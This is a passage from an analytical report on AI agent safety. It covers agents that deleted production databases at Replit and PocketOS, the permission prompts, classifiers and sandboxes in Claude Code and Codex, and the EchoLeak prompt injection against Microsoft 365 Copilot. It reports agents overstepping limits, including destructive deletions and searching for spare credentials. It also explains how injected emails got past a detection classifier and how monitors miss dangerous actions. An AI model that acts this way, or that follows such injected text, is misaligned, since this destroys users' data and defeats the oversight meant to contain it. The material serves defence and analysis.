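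Instructions also leave room for interpretation. Cursor's rule concerned git commands, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not one. A sensible programmer would apply the rule to both, as the agent did when it explained its actions afterwards. A token that worked only in staging would have restricted the agent however it interpreted the rule. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement built into the token system and the API.

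Instructions are still useful because permissions can't block every foolish action. An agent with permission to edit a file can fill it with nonsense, and only its training and instructions discourage this. In a legal dispute, the instructions may also be evidence that the customer never authorised the deletion. The hosting company could reply that it received a valid token and did what the token allowed.

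### Controls that would have prevented the loss

Five controls could have prevented each loss or made it easy to reverse. The table shows who could have supplied them.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Replit, by giving the live app its own database | PocketOS and Railway, by keeping credentials used in staging from working on live storage |
| Narrow keys | Replit, by letting its agent read live data but not change it | Railway, by making the narrow token the easy choice; PocketOS, by choosing one and keeping it out of the agent's reach |
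| Confirmation of destructive commands | Replit, before its agent ran the command | Cursor, before its agent sent the command; Railway, before carrying it out |
| Delayed deletion | Replit, by keeping deleted records for a time | Railway, by delaying deletions requested through its API |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Replit, whose rollback worked; SaaStr, by exporting a copy | Railway, whose off-site copies survived; PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere |

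PocketOS had a staging environment, but it did not protect production, because the agent found a key that worked in both. Separate systems therefore need separate credentials.

A confirmation step protects data only if the agent can't complete it. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, or to approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself. A text message to the owner's phone is safer, as is an email if the agent can't read the inbox. Cursor could also have required approval before running the command, and Crane quotes its documentation advertising "Destructive Guardrails" for this purpose. He doesn't say whether he had set the editor to require approval.

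Hosting companies have a good reason not to demand confirmation of every command, because programmers write scripts that create and delete resources automatically, often when nobody is at a keyboard. Abdelwahab notes that such scripts have long relied on Railway's API to carry out a valid command at once. Delaying deletion would interfere with scripts less than requiring confirmation, since a script can continue while the host keeps the data. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but not one made through its API, where programs can act faster than people. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

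Lemkin's agent erased records inside a database but did not delete the database itself, so a delay on deleting whole volumes or databases would not have protected those records. A host can restore erased records only if it keeps earlier versions of the database's contents, as Replit did.

The AI developer is missing from the table because training a model supplies none of these controls. Anthropic could train Claude to stop and ask when a credential fails, but PocketOS was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, and a newer model has since made a similar mistake. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data.

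PocketOS shares some of the blame, because it left a powerful token where its agent could find it and had no recent backup with another company. Cooper described the incident as a "rogue customer AI" using a token with full permissions, and one reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes. But Crane thought the token was for managing domains, and a platform that is secure by default would have issued a narrow token unless he asked for more. Railway was also in the best position to prevent the loss, since it had already built delayed deletion and only had to extend it to the API, which it did within days.

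### What the vendors changed

Replit announced changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. They included automatic separation of development and production databases, easier restoration, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a mode that limits the agent to planning and chatting. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented its loss entirely, but doubted that a planning mode was a real freeze. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation applied to all new apps.

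According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps it can read live data, but only from a read-only copy. Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, still reach production when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test them on a copy and applies them only after the customer approves. When a customer removes a whole production database, Replit keeps it for seven days.

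Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a dedicated Railway server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still bypass this server if it finds an old account-wide token on the disk, and the PocketOS agent did go looking for a key. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he says it makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

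Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Each host's improvements protect only its own customers. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent, which had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

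### Who bears the loss under the contract

Replit publishes a "shared responsibility model", a table that divides tasks between the company and its customers. Replit takes responsibility for the agent's harness, the infrastructure and backups of the databases it manages. Customers are responsible for their prompts, for reviewing the agent's code and for approving sensitive actions. Replit promises safeguards against prompt injection but does not guarantee that they will work.

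By this division, Replit would be mainly responsible for Lemkin's loss, because the fault lay in the harness and the database arrangement, and the agent never asked for the approval that the customer is supposed to give. Each approval step protects the customer's data and also gives the vendor a defence. If a customer today published a change that deleted a column of live data, Replit would have shown a warning and the customer would have approved the change, so Replit could point to its table and say that reviewing the change was the customer's job.

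The table assigns tasks but not financial liability for failing at them, which terms of service usually determine. Standard software terms commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap other claims at the fees paid over some months. A company that pays its host $50 a month under terms that cap claims at a year's fees could recover at most $600, even if a weekend without its records cost it thousands. Small customers can rarely negotiate these terms, although courts in some countries refuse to enforce them in cases of serious fault.

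Such terms can leave the company in the middle of the chain with most of the loss. The rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS, not with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. If PocketOS had to compensate them in full but could recover only a capped amount from its suppliers, it would pay the difference. The European Union's new product liability rules will cover some destroyed data, but in a dispute between businesses, a contract is still the more obvious place to start.

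Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Afterwards he praised Cooper for stepping in quickly. The remaining harm was mostly a weekend of lost work spread across many small businesses, few of which would find it worth a lawsuit.

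## Permission prompts and sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can work on a programmer's own computer. They can edit files there and run commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling the computer. Each company trains the model and builds the harness, so it can limit the agent through both. The company's default settings determine how much access the agent has unless the user changes them.

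Claude Code and Codex both combine an approval check with a sandbox. The approval check determines whether a command may run before it starts, based mostly on the command's text. The sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs. The operating system enforces these limits, so, as Anthropic points out, they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

### One command in Claude Code

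Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. Claude proposes "npm install", which downloads the software packages the project depends on. Programmers run this command all the time, but the packages come from the internet and can run their own code during installation.

Claude Code first compares the command with its permission rules, which users and employers can write and projects can include. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the command run at once. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the command to the programmer, who approves or refuses it. Manual was the usual starting mode until August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most paid plans. Interactive sessions on every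 plan now start in auto mode unless the user or employer has chosen another mode.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. According to Anthropic, the classifier's standard rules allow Claude to install packages that a project already lists, so it should approve "npm install". Under the same rules, it should block commands that download a program from the web and immediately run it, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to production systems, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It should also block searching for spare credentials, which the agent did before it deleted PocketOS's database.

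The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these are left out because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and text planted in a web page might mislead it. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

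A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier treats it as a reason to block matching actions. This is stronger than the freeze that Lemkin typed into Replit, because a separate model checks each reviewed action against it. But the limit exists only in the transcript, so it disappears if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

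The sandbox comes last, and it is off by default. If the programmer has turned it on, "npm install" can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the programmer has added. Its network traffic must go through a proxy, a program that checks each address against an allowlist, which starts empty. In Manual mode, the programmer gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new address. In auto mode, Claude lists the addresses along with the command, the classifier reviews both together, and any approval of those addresses applies only to that command.

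Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, so the network limit has to stop commands from sending that data out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent that can write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access.

### The same command in Codex

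Codex applies the sandbox first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes default settings that let Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but block those commands from using the network. Codex therefore has to ask for approval to run "npm install", which needs the network.

Shi's *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a reading of Codex's source code, describes a series of controls. One policy classifies the command, another determines whether a human must review it, the sandbox mode defines what it can access, and the operating system enforces that limit.

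The programmer answers the request unless they have switched on Auto-review, which passes it to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions this agent should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. The agent reviews only actions that need approval, mostly because they would leave the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier has more actions to review because Claude Code does not use a sandbox by default.

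A programmer who expects many downloads can turn on network access for commands. That setting alone lets commands reach the whole internet. To restrict them to domains on an allowlist, the programmer must also turn on a second feature, which is off by default. Rules that block a domain override rules that allow it.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI retired Codex's "untrusted" approval policy in August 2026. The policy was meant for unfamiliar projects and made Codex ask before every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already restricted that command.

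### Defaults, off switches and employers' controls

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer by default | The classifier | The user |
| Sandbox by default | Off; unavailable on native Windows | On |
| Runs without review | File reads and most edits in the project folder | Edits and commands in the project folder that need no network |
| Network access for commands | Subject to the classifier; with the sandbox on, an allowlist that starts empty | Off until the user approves a request or changes the setting |
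| Off switch | "bypassPermissions" mode | "danger-full-access" mode, or a flag nicknamed "yolo" |
| Employer can enforce | Sandbox, allowlist, and a ban on auto or bypass mode | Network rules, choice of reviewer, and part of the reviewer's policy |

Users of either product can switch off nearly all of its protection. The first time someone starts an interactive session with Claude Code's bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. A few protections remain, such as a prompt before the agent deletes the user's home folder. Another setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously", removes that prompt too. The "yolo" flag in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI's desktop app shows automatic review and full access in the permissions menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

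An employer can take these choices away from its programmers. Anthropic's "managed settings" override a programmer's own, and an administrator can use them to require the sandbox. But if the sandbox can't start on a machine, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to approval in most modes. Administrators have to disable these two behaviours separately. They also have to lock lists such as the network allowlist so that programmers can't add their own entries.

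These controls are most useful to companies with someone to manage them. A freelancer, or a firm as small as PocketOS, is more likely to rely on the defaults.

### Approval fatigue

Both companies call users' declining attention to repeated prompts "fatigue." Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports from usage data that people approved about 93% of prompts in Claude Code. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans.

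Most requests are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's Auto-review approves an even higher share, which OpenAI regards as a sign that it works well. To measure users' attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic ran such an experiment through a research vendor with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed,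 and 110 got past both.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and faced few consequences for mistakes, so someone protecting a live customer database might do considerably better. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product that performed best in it.

Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day for 20 working days, and 10 of the 2,000 requests are dangerous. At an approval rate of 97%, the programmer refuses 60 requests, which would be enough to stop all 10 dangerous ones if the programmer identified them. The next table shows how many dangerous requests would be approved on average under other assumptions.

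| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| User who refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 9.7 |
| Tester early in a session | About 17% | 8.3 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Auto mode in the same study | 89% | 1.1 |

Tiredness accounts for little of the problem here, since the tester approves 9.5 dangerous requests when tired and still approves 8.3 when fresh. Showing fewer prompts would therefore help less than the term "approval fatigue" implies, unless people also read the remaining ones differently.

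Sandboxes save time by greatly reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use, but published no sample size or period. In the example, that cut would leave 16 prompts a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after 3. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Auto-review stops for a human roughly 200 times less often.

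### How often automatic approval is wrong

An automatic reviewer can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's two-stage classifier illustrates this trade-off. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case and may allow it.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

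| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Codex: synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 0.7% |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | 9.8% |

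These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each company wrote its own tests. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

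Codex's prompt injection figure depends heavily on what counts as an attack. The 0.7% covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outsiders. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. To estimate wrongful refusals, they used requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. It probably wrongly blocks at most 0.9%, since staff may have approved some requests they should have refused.

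Outside testers have examined both products at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its classifier in response. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed, including those in a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode's classifier explains little of this difference, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

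Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign people to modes at random, so manual approval may look worse because programmers chose it for their riskiest work.

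### The dispute over defaults

Both companies argue that strict defaults are less safe than they appear, because users get around them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. On this view, a default should be judged by the protection users keep, so an automatic reviewer they leave on is better than prompts they turn off.

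Strict settings also slow work down. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although those who were eager to adopt it may already have been more productive. Sandboxes also break some tools. For example, most database programs can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an address on the allowlist. The usual fix is to run such a program outside the sandbox, where it has all of the user's access.

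One argument against looser defaults is that they may be worse for users who did read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A careful programmer can return to Manual mode or write an ask rule, but only if they know that the default has changed. Anthropic relies on a notice in the product to tell them.

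Permission prompts have never done much to protect people who can't read shell commands. Anthropic acknowledged this when it designed Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and had it run code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. As a result, the classifier will also make decisions for many people who can't check them.

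Automatic reviewers have limits that better training may not remove. If a user unknowingly passes on an attacker's instructions, the resulting action looks authorised, and Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on files and network traffic help. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because it never examines actions inside the sandbox. Allowlists are imperfect too. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which may include uploading files.

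OpenAI's default is closer to what Secure by Design calls "secure by default", because users have to act to loosen it. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "can't stand alone", yet most Claude Code users get the classifier without the sandbox. The technical obstacles to sandboxing are real, but they don't apply to every machine or project. Both products can combine a sandbox with an automatic reviewer for the few actions that leave it. This combination would answer much of the criticism from both sides, but neither company makes it the default.

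The choice of reviewer may also affect who is liable for a mistake. If a programmer approved a deletion, the vendor can point to the approval, as Replit could under its shared responsibility table. In auto mode, the vendor's own classifier makes the decision, so the vendor could not say that the customer had reviewed the command. It could still cite the liability limits in its contract and its warning that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Bypass mode puts the vendor in a stronger position, because the user has accepted a dialog about responsibility.

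### Permissions for a single task

Most permission rules outlast the task that prompted them. If a programmer approves a web address for one download and clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code may still use that address in later sessions without asking. Researchers have proposed tying an agent's authority to the task instead.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that whoever delegates a task should decide at the same time how much authority to grant with it. That decision would depend on the task's impact and reversibility, which the Five Eyes agencies also consider, and on how easily someone can verify the result. For irreversible tasks, the paper recommends tighter control and "liability firebreaks". A single permission mode for a whole session can't make these distinctions, but a classifier that examines each action can make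 some of them.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow two ideas from research on human organisations. "Span of control" is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. They apply it to the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error, which they expect to vary with the task. The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's models comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and when one agent passes work to another, a small misunderstanding can spread down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is technically permitted but ambiguous in context. That would bring back some interruptions, but when a person has something to decide.

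Claude Code and Codex already limit some permissions to a single action or stage of work. Claude Code's classifier normally treats a user's approval of a destructive action as covering that action once. When a Codex user overrules Auto-review, OpenAI applies the override to one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. In the cloud version of Codex, passwords and keys are available during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. Removing them is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone judging a request correctly.

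Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that controlling which resources an agent can reach doesn't legally establish whose authority it acts under or who is responsible for the result. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and having software check each act against machine-readable contracts and laws. If an agent ordered a paid service during an installation, for example, the software would check whether the agent had authority to bind its owner to the purchase. This system would need a legal registry and common technical standards, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

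## The data leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the vendor's duty to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain a company's internal data from Copilot just by emailing one of its employees. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

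The email contained instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could follow those instructions and put internal data into a web request that the outsider could see. The employee did not have to click anything, so reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings assume that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user.

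The repair took between four and five months. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May 2025 and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities (TechSpot, *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*). Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the time taken was on the "very high side". Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

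Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which a malicious email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. When Aim reported EchoLeak, which needed no click, Microsoft had known for almost a year that an email could make Copilot expose its user's data.

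### Three kinds of access in one assistant

The programmer Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. An assistant with only two of these can't leak a company's private data to outsiders. Meta's Rule of Two uses the same idea but also covers agents that change things.

Copilot followed ordinary access rules, reading only what the employee was entitled to read. But a stranger's email could direct this access, which makes Copilot a confused deputy like the compiler at Tymshare. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers object that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data".

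| Access removed | What a malicious email could still do | What the customer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Distort answers about outside material | Answers based on the company's own files |
| Outsiders' text | Nothing, unless its text reached Copilot some other way, such as in a shared document | Summaries of mail from clients and suppliers |
| A way out | Mislead the employee who reads the answer | Images and links from outside sites; automatic sending |

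Blocking the ways data can leave affects customers least, since few need an office assistant to load images from unknown websites. But the vendor has to find all of them. In Aim's attack, Copilot could not send an email by itself, and Microsoft had restricted the websites its answers could load content from. However, one of the permitted Microsoft services could contact other sites, a weakness of allowlists that Anthropic has also noted.

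Since then, Microsoft has given Copilot more ways to send data out. Collab365's *Microsoft issues security rules for AI agents that can now send emails* reports on security documentation from June 2026 for Copilot features that send email, create documents and change calendar entries.

### Why filters were not enough

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the malicious instructions and indirect when the instructions are in material the agent reads, as in EchoLeak. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups the defences against indirect injection by where they act. A developer can train the model to give instructions in documents less weight than the user's. A vendor can filter incoming text or mark it to show the model where it came from. The vendor can also set limits outside the model, such as sandboxes and permission checks.

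Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions in incoming text. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were addressed to a human colleague. Better training would catch more such emails, but the classifier's task is inherently difficult because honest business emails often contain instructions too. The wording of "Please send me the latest figures" doesn't show whether a client or a thief wrote it.

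Reddy and Gujral suggest placing tags around outside text and telling the model never to obey anything between them. This takes little effort and probably helps. But the model still has to follow that instruction, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that defences which depend on a model's learned behaviour offer no firm guarantee.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, prevents malicious text from choosing an agent's actions, without needing to recognise the text as malicious. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He was not a neutral judge, since CaMeL develops his earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

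Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the notes of Monday's meeting and send Maria a summary. The first model, the planner, receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Maria. This program fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order.

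An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the notes and passes them to a second model, the reader, which writes the summary. If an outsider has planted an instruction in the notes to send a copy to a competitor, the reader may well try to follow it. But it can only write a strange summary, because it has no tools for sending email and the program has no step for emailing the competitor.

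The outsider could also try to corrupt a step that is already in the program. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to everyone listed in the notes, the outsider could have added an address to the list. To catch this, the interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and the summary inherits the labels of the notes. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's security policies, one of which might forbid sending internal notes to outside addresses. It can then block the action or, according to TechSpot, ask the user to confirm it.

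Some attacks remain possible. A planted line can still make the summary false, and Maria may act on it. If the program's next step depends on whether the notes mention a deadline, whoever edits the notes can choose that step. People also have to write the policies, and a careless policy could let the data out.

CaMeL alone might not have stopped EchoLeak. The stranger's email could not have made Copilot search for additional files, because the planner would never have read it. But if the employee's question had already called for both the email and internal files, the reader would have seen them together and could have hidden internal data in its answer. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when Microsoft's software displayed Copilot's answer. CaMeL checks data at tool calls, so to prevent this Microsoft would have had to treat displaying an answer as a tool call, with its own policy on outside web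 addresses.

### Hijacking rates and the cost of CaMeL

Researchers often measure hijacking with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent performs 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading material that may contain injections. One task is to count the day's appointments, and one injection is an instruction to send a security code to an attacker. CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

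Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model, with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

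The two newest models resisted nearly every attack without help. This is progress, and it matches the low rates that Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code. A model can also score well because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. This may often have been true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 28% of its ordinary tasks.

But real attackers can invent new attacks, which a benchmark of known attacks doesn't test. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn against reading GPT-5.5's result of zero as proof that it is immune, because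 a large test with adaptive attackers found some successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

An attacker can also keep trying, because sending emails costs almost nothing. If one malicious email in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who sends a thousand has about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter may therefore be too high for an assistant that can read a company's contracts.

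CaMeL protects agents but reduces the number of tasks they complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Much of the difficulty is that the planner must write its program before anyone has seen the data. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't revise the program when a document contains something unexpected. CaMeL also prevents an assistant from carrying out a user's request to "do whatever the client's email asks."

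The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three protected agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The coordinating agent did not follow an instruction planted in the applicant database, but it copied the text into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness affects practically any such team in which some tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent is secure by itself.

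Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass data to one another separately from instructions, so the receiving planner never reads the data. It stopped every attack in the test and lowered the two strongest models' scores on AssetOpsBench by less than one further point. But it requires all the agents in a team to follow the same protocol, which a customer who combines agents from several vendors can't arrange alone.

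CaMeL is one of several designs that give up some usefulness for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. All the designs in the paper deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, a limit that vendors of general assistants will find hard to advertise.

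### What a vendor owes when the flaw remains

A vendor can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty code. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak closed one route of attack, but Copilot still runs on a model that can treat a stranger's text as instructions from its user. TechSpot reports that Microsoft first tried to block the flaw's pathways in each affected app, and that this failed partly because the AI behaved unpredictably. The duty to repair must therefore include limiting the damage from future flaws.

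Speed still matters, because only the vendor can repair a hosted service, and customers may have no way to notice an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that in ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring would necessarily have recorded it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, in roughly half the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak, though the two flaws may not have been equally hard to fix.

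Microsoft had good reason to keep EchoLeak secret while it worked on the repair, since a public warning would have helped attackers find the flaw. But it could have narrowed Copilot's access in the meantime without explaining why, for example by excluding mail from outside the company. Customers would have lost some useful summaries for a few months, which seems reasonable given that Microsoft itself rated the flaw as critical. Microsoft could reply that it saw no attacks and that thousands of businesses relied on the feature.

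According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications. An option protects only customers who know about it and switch it on. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* emphasized the default. Under the Secure by Design principles, the vendor would exclude outside mail by default and let the customer add it.

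Warnings are a poor substitute for such limits. An employee warned that emails may manipulate Copilot still can't see the hidden instructions and can hardly stop receiving email. An administrator can act on a warning if it comes with a setting, such as one that blocks Copilot from the legal department's files. Without such a setting, the warning mainly helps the vendor, which can later say that the customer knew the risk.

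European Union product law and the United Kingdom's voluntary codes cover the reporting and repair of vulnerabilities, but a negligence claim would also raise the question of design. After EchoLeak, a vendor would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of leak. It could argue that CaMeL would have made its product fail too many tasks. That defence is plausible when the loss is 20 points, but it will weaken if the loss keeps shrinking as models improve. It also does not excuse a vendor from less disruptive measures, such as refusing to load outside content in answers that draw on private files.

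### Microsoft's tools for agents that stray

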